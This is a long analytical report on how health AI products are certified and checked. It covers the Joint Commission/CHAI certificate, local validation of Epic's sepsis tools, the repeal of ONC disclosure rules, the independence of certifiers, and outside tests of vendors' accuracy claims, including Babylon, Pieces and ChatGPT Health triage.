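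The coalition replies that start-ups, hospitals and patient groups are also members, and that its guidance is voluntary. HIT Consultant (2025) quotes CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, as saying that the aim is to make responsible AI usable in hospitals across the country, whatever their resources. But 3,000 organisations can't all draft a standard, so the size of the membership doesn't show who has influence. CHAI would be more persuasive if it published who drafted each document, who paid for the work, and which objections the drafters rejected. The argument that the guidance is voluntary is stronger, but it weakens if an accreditor adopts the guidance.

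### What the new certificate covers

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, which can use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In June 2025 it formed a partnership with CHAI to write guidance and develop a certificate (Joint Commission, 2025). The guidance, released in September, is non-binding, and its main themes include governance, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The guidance also recommends local validation and monitoring (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025).

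The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certificate became available in June 2026. It is voluntary and open to hospitals and health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, became the first holder in July. It reports that the reviewers examined governance, privacy, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, informing patients, and staff training (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). Even if others have since followed, the holders are probably a tiny fraction of the more than 22,000 organisations that the Joint Commission accredits or certifies.

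All six areas concern the hospital's procedures. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the scheme doesn't evaluate or certify individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian says reviewers trace every tool as they would in a hospital survey, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). In an ordinary survey, inspectors follow a patient's path through the hospital and question the staff at each step. If they followed a sepsis alert this way, they might discover that nobody knows whom to tell when it fails, but they would learn how many septic patients it misses only if the hospital had already counted them.

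Two certified hospitals could therefore be using the same bad product. Good procedures ought to help them notice, but the evidence on hospital accreditation in general is discouraging. Lam and colleagues' *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) compared privately accredited hospitals with hospitals reviewed by state inspectors. About 10.2% of patients died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation did no better than those with other accreditors. The result gives some reason to doubt that a certificate from a private body means safer care, though it doesn't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had passed some kind of inspection.

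### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A certificate for good procedures is worth more if one of those procedures is a proper test of the model. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that each hospital needs its own local validation, because success at other hospitals can't show that a model will work there.

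Part of the variation comes from how common a condition is at each hospital. Imagine an alert that catches 80% of sepsis cases and goes off wrongly for 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half the alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and staff soon learn that about six in seven are wrong. The alert has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both hospitals, but the second might be better off without it.

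Other differences change the accuracy itself. If one hospital measures blood lactate in the emergency department and another waits until patients reach a ward, a model that relies on lactate will raise the alarm later at the second hospital. The Epic sepsis tool is the best-known product whose performance differed between sites. Performance can also change within one hospital, for example when doctors adopt a new test or the vendor updates the model.

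Hospitals often begin a local test by running the software on current patients for some weeks with its alerts hidden from staff, then comparing the alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses. If the results are good enough, the hospital chooses the risk score that will trigger an alert, which means deciding how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more case. It then switches the alerts on, perhaps on a single ward, and repeats the comparison every few months and after each update.

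The later comparisons are harder to interpret because staff are now acting on the alerts. If a nurse responds by treating an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records show a false alarm. A tool that works well can therefore seem to get worse. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording what staff did after each alert.

Records of what people did with the software's output can also show how often human review changes the result. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). So people approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because the vendor may have designed it to pass doubtful cases to a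 person. But vendors in the pilot earn part of their pay from savings on denials, and without these records outsiders wouldn't have known how many requests were approved only after human review.

### Hospitals without the staff or the cases

Many hospitals, though far from all, do some local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all surveyed hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test.

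The federal government's 2024 survey, which found predictive AI in 71% of hospitals, gave higher figures. About four in five of the hospitals that used it said they evaluated accuracy, and about three in four said they evaluated bias. Practice may have improved in a year. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and a "yes" could cover anything from three months of silent testing to a quick look at a few dozen charts.

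Small hospitals have too few cases, as well as too few staff, to measure an AI tool's accuracy precisely. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, sees 20 sepsis cases a year. If its alert catches 14 of these, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A large hospital with 800 cases could measure the rate to within about three percentage points. To get within five points, the rural hospital would need about 320 cases, which would take 16 years to collect, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then.

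This seems to me the most serious practical objection to local validation as a general rule. More money for each hospital wouldn't fully answer it, because funding doesn't increase the number of cases a hospital has.

If sixteen similar rural hospitals pooled their cases, they would have about 320 a year between them, and one analyst could serve them all. A pooled result might hide a hospital where the tool works badly because the laboratory reports results in an unusual way, but each hospital would still learn much more from it than from its own 20 cases.

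### The disclosure rule and its withdrawal

Hospitals that can't test a tool can at least read what its maker knows about it, if the maker has to disclose it. Since January 2025, US rules have required such disclosure for many predictive tools in health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and more than 96% of them use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

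A developer that supplies a predictive tool within certified software must give users 31 facts about it, which ONC calls source attributes. They include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is suitable for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. They also cover any external validation and who did it, so buyers can see whether anyone other than the developer has tested the tool. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, and a developer with no external results can comply by saying so. Even that disclosure would help a hospital choose between two sepsis alerts.

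ONC has decided to end this requirement. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and dropping the AI disclosures. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the plan in February, comparing the disclosures to a nutrition label, and a large majority of the public comments opposed removing them. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the disclosures. The change takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

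Developers will also lose a related duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this change ends federal certification audits of how they monitor model drift, the decline in a model's performance as patients and medical practice change. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not the cost of the AI disclosures alone.

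ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC is probably right about clinicians, but as Nonalgorithmic and some commenters point out, the hospital staff who buy and oversee software needed the information most. The argument about the FDA is even weaker, because in January 2026 the FDA widened the range of decision-support software that it doesn't review. Many predictive tools will therefore have neither FDA review nor a duty to disclose.

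Hospitals can write the 31 items into their contracts and require new answers with every update. A chain of 40 hospitals can probably insist on this. A single rural hospital that depends on one records supplier has much less bargaining power and is also the least able to run its own tests.

### Certifiers that depend on their clients' fees

Certifiers usually earn their fees from the organisations they inspect. Hospitals, for example, pay the Joint Commission for accreditation, and a hospital that dislikes its findings can switch to another accreditor. This can affect judgement even without bribery, because an inspector who fails too many clients will lose business.

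The standard warning in medicine is the scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For about a decade, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and some 300,000 women worldwide received them. PIP had hired a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whose approval of PIP's quality system allowed the company to sell the implants in Europe. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone before the inspectors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

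The fee was only part of the problem. PIP deceived TÜV, and TÜV argued that the law didn't require it to test the implants. The EU's highest court largely agreed in 2017, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French judges later found that TÜV had been negligent. An honest, publicly funded certifier might also have missed the fraud if it had only checked documents and visited by appointment. EU law now requires certifiers to make unannounced inspections and test samples.

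This is a reason to be cautious about the Joint Commission's AI certificate, which covers procedures, not products. The comparison has limits, because a hospital that buys a sepsis alert wants it to work and has little motive to hide the alert's faults from an inspector. PIP is a closer parallel to a scheme in which AI developers hire their own testers.

Some remedies for the payment problem have experimental support. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings as just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year,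 they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment or from pooled fees. Smokestack emissions are also easier to recheck than medical advice. But health AI could still have a similar scheme, in which developers would pay into a fund according to their sales and an administrator would draw a laboratory at random from those qualified in the relevant specialty. The laboratory would earn the same fee whether the product passed or failed, and a second laboratory would repeat a sample of the tests.

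Public reports are another remedy, and hospital accreditation shows why they matter. The Joint Commission generally keeps its inspection findings confidential. In 2017 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about 350 hospitals had kept the commission's accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements. Also in 2017, Medicare officials proposed making accreditors publish their reports but then dropped the idea. Even a one-page public report with each AI certificate would help if it listed the tools the hospital had tested, the number of patients in each test and the results.

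### The standards body that AI companies are planning

The largest AI developers want a certifier for their own industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan in which industry would pay, a board of independent experts would review models, and the federal government would oversee the work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

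By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the work the day after that report. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a later report by The Information that gives the body's tentative name and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the new plan has none because a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

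The companies' plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, stress that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body without a supervising agency would lack most of what distinguishes FINRA from a trade association. It is unclear from the reported plans what the AI body could do to a member that failed a test.

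Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, thinks outside testing is valuable but can't change companies' behaviour by itself. She thinks it also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults that testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

Nothing in the published plans suggests that the body would check health products. Hassabis's examples of what to test were cybersecurity and biological threats, and "biological threats" here means help with making a weapon. The standard would presumably cover the models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI might have to show that a new version won't help someone build a weapon, but not that it recognises a heart attack. Incident reporting could be more relevant to patients if the standard counted serious harm from medical advice as an incident.

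Most companies that sell health AI would probably be outside the scheme. Hospital prediction tools are far too small to count as advanced models. The working group also doesn't expect to include most developers of open models at first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. A start-up could therefore build a symptom checker on an open model without the new body testing the checker or the model.

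## Have developers' figures held up when others tested the product?

The case for outside checking is weaker if companies' own figures are usually right. Outside testers have confirmed some of those figures, but they have also found products that did much worse than advertised. The first version of Epic's sepsis tool did much worse in outside tests than Epic's figures suggested, while results for the second version closely matched them. Hospital prediction tools give the best comparisons because hospitals record which patients later fell ill.

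### Epic's first sepsis tool

Epic released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In documentation for its customers, the company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

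Suppose a tool gives two patients with sepsis scores of 8 and 4, and five patients without it scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it makes ten pairs. The 8 is higher than all five scores in the group without sepsis and the 4 is higher than three of them, so the tool ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.80.

The AUROC doesn't show how many alerts staff will get. If this tool sends an alert at a score of 6 or more, it catches one of the two sepsis patients and raises one false alarm. At 4 or more, it catches both but raises two false alarms. Hospitals therefore also need to know a tool's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) and the share of its alerts that are correct.

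In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. With alerts set at a score of 6, the tool flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already spotted most of those cases, and only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

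The gap came mainly from how each side defined a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

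Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the tool's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home or died | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
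| Scores before staff also began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The first version of the tool used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise, and this counted as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Records also hold less information early in a stay, which explains some of the drop in the table. Even so, a tool that does no better than chance before treatment starts can't give doctors much warning.

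Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that each hospital needs to tune the tool. It also said the tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about tuning is fair for false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of cases. The threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on it.

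AUROCs also varied between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a 2023 study of nine. The tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The revised sepsis tool

These results are partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on it had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the criticism may not have prompted the change. Epic switched to an international definition of sepsis known as Sepsis-3, used a more flexible kind of model, and let each hospital train the tool on its own past patients.

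In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, which confirms the company's figure. This is especially convincing because they included Singh and Andrew Wong, who had both worked on the critical 2021 study.

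The tool still raised many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the tool caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
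| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column reflects Epic's advice not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if blood count results aren't back. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without those results. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining 70% is only 42% of all sepsis cases. An alert within an hour of arrival might not have helped the excluded patients much, but a hospital that read only the AUROC wouldn't know the tool had no reliable score for them.

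The thresholds also show why hospitals need to validate the product locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

Staff in the four systems could see the tool's alerts during the test, and the alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotic and laboratory orders that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. That would make the tool look more accurate than it is. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from staff during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other common definitions. At one reasonable threshold, the tool caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case.

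About two-thirds of the Boston visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A tool can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, so these visits raise the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75.

The mix of patients may also explain part of the earlier gap. When Wong and colleagues ran the first version of the tool on visits from their four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one system it reached the accuracy Epic had originally reported. It still did worse than the new version in all four. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out.

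### Epic's other prediction tools

Epic sells tools that predict many things besides sepsis. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 outside studies of these tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Six tools had both a figure from Epic and at least one outside result:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
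|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Two of Epic's six figures nearly matched the outside results, one was slightly high, and three were much too high. All six outside results were lower than Epic's. If outside results were equally likely to land above or below the company's figure, all six would be lower only about once in 64 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

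Some of the comparisons are unfair to Epic because the patients were not typical. The readmission studies include one from Switzerland, one of cancer patients and one of patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. At three Duke hospitals in North Carolina, where the patients were more typical, the readmission tool scored 0.72 to 0.76, in line with Epic's figure of 0.73. Differences between patients explain less of the mortality tool's shortfall. Two of its three outside studies covered cancer patients, but it scored only 0.82 in the third, which covered more than 215,000 older adults.

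Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that others had since validated its current sepsis model. Both statements are correct, but hospitals will have to wait for outside tests of the new versions of the other tools.

A tool can match its developer's figure and still do no better than a simpler method. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared several deterioration scores at seven hospitals. Epic's tool reached about 0.81, consistent with the company's figure, but a simple points system that uses no AI reached about 0.83.

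Medical prediction models often perform worse on new patients, so a gap alone doesn't show that a company exaggerated. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies of sepsis models and found that performance dropped in external validation. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) found that 81% of 86 imaging algorithms did worse on outside data, 24% of them by at least 0.10. The performance of Epic's first sepsis model and its tools for predicting mortality and missed appointments fell by about 0.10 or more.

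### Babylon Health's exam result

Babylon Health, a London company that worked with Britain's National Health Service, announced in June 2018 that its symptom-checking chatbot had done better than doctors on exam questions. It said the chatbot scored 81% on sample questions from the exam for trainee family doctors, compared with an average pass mark of 72%, according to MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, insisted that no app could do a trained doctor's work, Jackson (2018) reported in *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*.

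Babylon was more careful in its own paper than in its publicity. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave the chatbot 15 questions from one part of the exam and 36 from another. It got 13 (87%) and 27 (75%) right, which averages to 81%. Overall, it got 40 of 51 right, or 78%. With so few questions, its true score could plausibly be from 65% to 87%, so the test couldn't show that the chatbot was above the pass mark.

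Babylon also counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the chatbot's top three suggestions. The paper acknowledged that the result didn't show the chatbot could pass the full exam, which tests many other skills.

Whether the chatbot outscored the doctors could depend on how many suggestions Babylon counted. On a separate set of 30 vignettes, the chatbot's top suggestion was correct in 70% of cases and the doctors' in 75%. When Babylon counted the top three, the chatbot scored 97% and the doctors 90%.

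The paper's main experiment used 100 vignettes. Family doctors, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, and seven other doctors and the chatbot each tried to diagnose them. The chatbot listed the correct condition in 80% of cases, and the doctors did in 84%. An outside judge found the chatbot's advice on urgency safe in 97% of cases, compared with 93% for the doctors.

Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out in *Paper Review* (2018) that the vignettes covered only conditions the chatbot already knew about, that doctors rather than real patients supplied the symptoms, and that Babylon had not tested whether any differences could be due to chance. One of the seven doctors did far worse than the others and handled the most cases. Without that doctor, the humans beat the chatbot on every measure of diagnosis, but their average for safe urgency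 advice rose only to about 94%, still below the chatbot's.

Later in 2018, Coiera and two colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that the chatbot might perform significantly worse than doctors, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'*. They criticised the existing evidence but did not produce a new measurement. The closest thing to an outside figure came in 2020 from a rival, the German company Ada Health. *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions and urgency advice?* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) tested eight apps on 200 vignettes. Babylon's app had the right condition in its top three only 32% of the time, mainly because it offered no suggestion for almost half the vignettes. When it gave advice on urgency, the advice was safe 95% of the time, close to Babylon's own figure of 97%.

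When others tested Babylon's product, its claim about safe triage held up fairly well, but its claim about diagnosis did badly. Ada's own app came top in Ada's study, and that ranking deserves the same suspicion as Babylon's exam score. But Ada had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's safety, so its result for Babylon's triage is more credible.

By late 2019, people in several countries had used Babylon's symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, according to company figures reported in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion and collapsed in August 2023, when it closed its US business and administrators sold its main British operations. It failed because it was losing a lot of money, so its collapse isn't evidence about the chatbot's accuracy. But its history shows that a company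 can grow for years on a claim that nobody has properly tested.

### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. An AI model hallucinates when it makes up a false or misleading statement. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a rate of under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" hallucinations and under 0.001%, which is the same rate, for "critical" ones.

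At least four large Texas hospitals used the software, and Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If Pieces' severe error rate refers to whole summaries, fewer than 54 contained a severe error. If it refers to individual statements, and each summary has 20, there could be more than 1,000 severe errors. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. A wrong drug dose surely does, but reviewers could disagree about a missing allergy or a wrong date of surgery.

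Such a low rate is also very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. An automated checker could check them much faster, but then the claim would depend on how many errors the checker misses.

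In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces over the figures, which his office called "likely inaccurate". Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the main condition is that Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The duty to define the metrics covers all the company's advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

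Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. It told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The company paid no money. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it early.

This case is weaker evidence than Epic's because the settlement didn't produce a competing error rate. Texas alleged that Pieces' error rate was probably wrong, and the company said it was right. An auditor's report could have resolved the dispute, but the settlement let Pieces publish definitions instead. Definitions would at least help a hospital judge the claim, and Pieces could have included them from the start.

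### How many authorised devices have outside evidence

Epic's tools have had far more outside testing than most health AI. Many products have no outside figure to compare with the company's.

Radiology software has the most complete counts of published studies. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of 173 AI products on sale in Europe in 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. But the share of papers with no vendor involvement fell from 49% to 45%, a change small enough to be chance. Most papers measured only technical performance or diagnostic accuracy.

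American reviews are less encouraging. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, and randomised trials for only 22. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of devices and stated that there had been none for 24%.

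Companies can give the FDA data that they never publish, so a device without a published paper may still have been tested, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen good evidence. But hospitals choosing between products and researchers checking a company's figure can't see that evidence. The FDA has authorised hundreds more devices since these reviews, so the current percentages could be higher or lower.

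### What research on drug companies adds

The standard summary of decades of research on company-funded medical trials is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It combined papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results for the product 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 76 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

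Sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Companies may have got better results by comparing their products with weak alternatives or by not publishing disappointing studies. They may also have chosen to fund trials of products that were likely to work, which wouldn't be a bias.

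AI developers have the same opportunities because they choose the comparison, such as doctors without AI or a rival's older model, and decide what to publish. The finding about methods is probably the most useful one for AI. OpenAI's HealthBench papers look careful, but so did most of the drug trials, which suggests that readers can't detect the effect by judging how careful a company's study looks.

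The 27% figure describes how often studies were favourable, not how much they exaggerated, so it can't be used to mark down a company's benchmark score. Drug trials also have protections that benchmarks usually lack, such as public registration before the trial starts, and the lack of them could make the effect larger in AI. On the other hand, a developer that exaggerates a score on a public benchmark is more likely to be caught, because outsiders can rerun the test in an afternoon, while repeating a drug trial takes years.

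### Which tests get published

The documented cases probably don't show how often companies' figures fail, because failures attract more attention than confirmations. Suppose outsiders test 100 products and confirm the companies' figures for 70. If 80% of the failures but only 30% of the confirmations are published, readers will see 24 failures and 21 confirmations. More than half of the published tests would contradict the company, compared with 30% of all the tests.

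Researchers also tend to pick products they already suspect. The Michigan team had good reason to test Epic's sepsis tool, because many hospitals used it and little outside evidence existed, but they didn't choose it as a typical example of health AI.

The bias can also favour developers. A hospital that paid for a tool and found it useless may prefer to switch it off without publicising the result, and its staff may not want to quarrel with the company that supplies their records system. Patel and colleagues worry more about this bias, and warn that missing unfavourable studies could make their averages for Epic's tools too high.

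Nobody has measured which bias is stronger. Researchers could reduce both by choosing products at random from a public list, such as the FDA's, and committing in advance to publish every result. Testing even 50 products this way would give a better estimate of how often developers' figures hold up than all the cases that have made the news.

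## Are outside tests more reliable? The ChatGPT Health triage study

Outside testers caught the faults in Epic's first sepsis tool, but outside tests can also have faults. A study of ChatGPT Health, the consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, attracted a lot of attention for finding that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The study's cases, the chatbot's replies and the journal reviewers' criticisms are all public, so anyone can trace where the 52% came from.

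### The Mount Sinai study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from January 9 to 11, starting two days after its launch, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Most of the researchers work at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They chose the cases, set the correct answers and graded the replies themselves, so the study does well on most of the five questions about independence.

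The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to a possible blood clot. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, making 60 vignettes. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the problem was, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. With two options for each detail, each vignette had 16 variants, giving 960 responses in total.

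Three doctors on the team independently decided how urgent each case was, using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted only one answer, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the vignettes with one accepted answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
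| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health never sent patients to the emergency department when they could have stayed at home. When it got these cases wrong, it usually advised booking an appointment. In the other half of the vignettes, only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lowest level the doctors considered safe.

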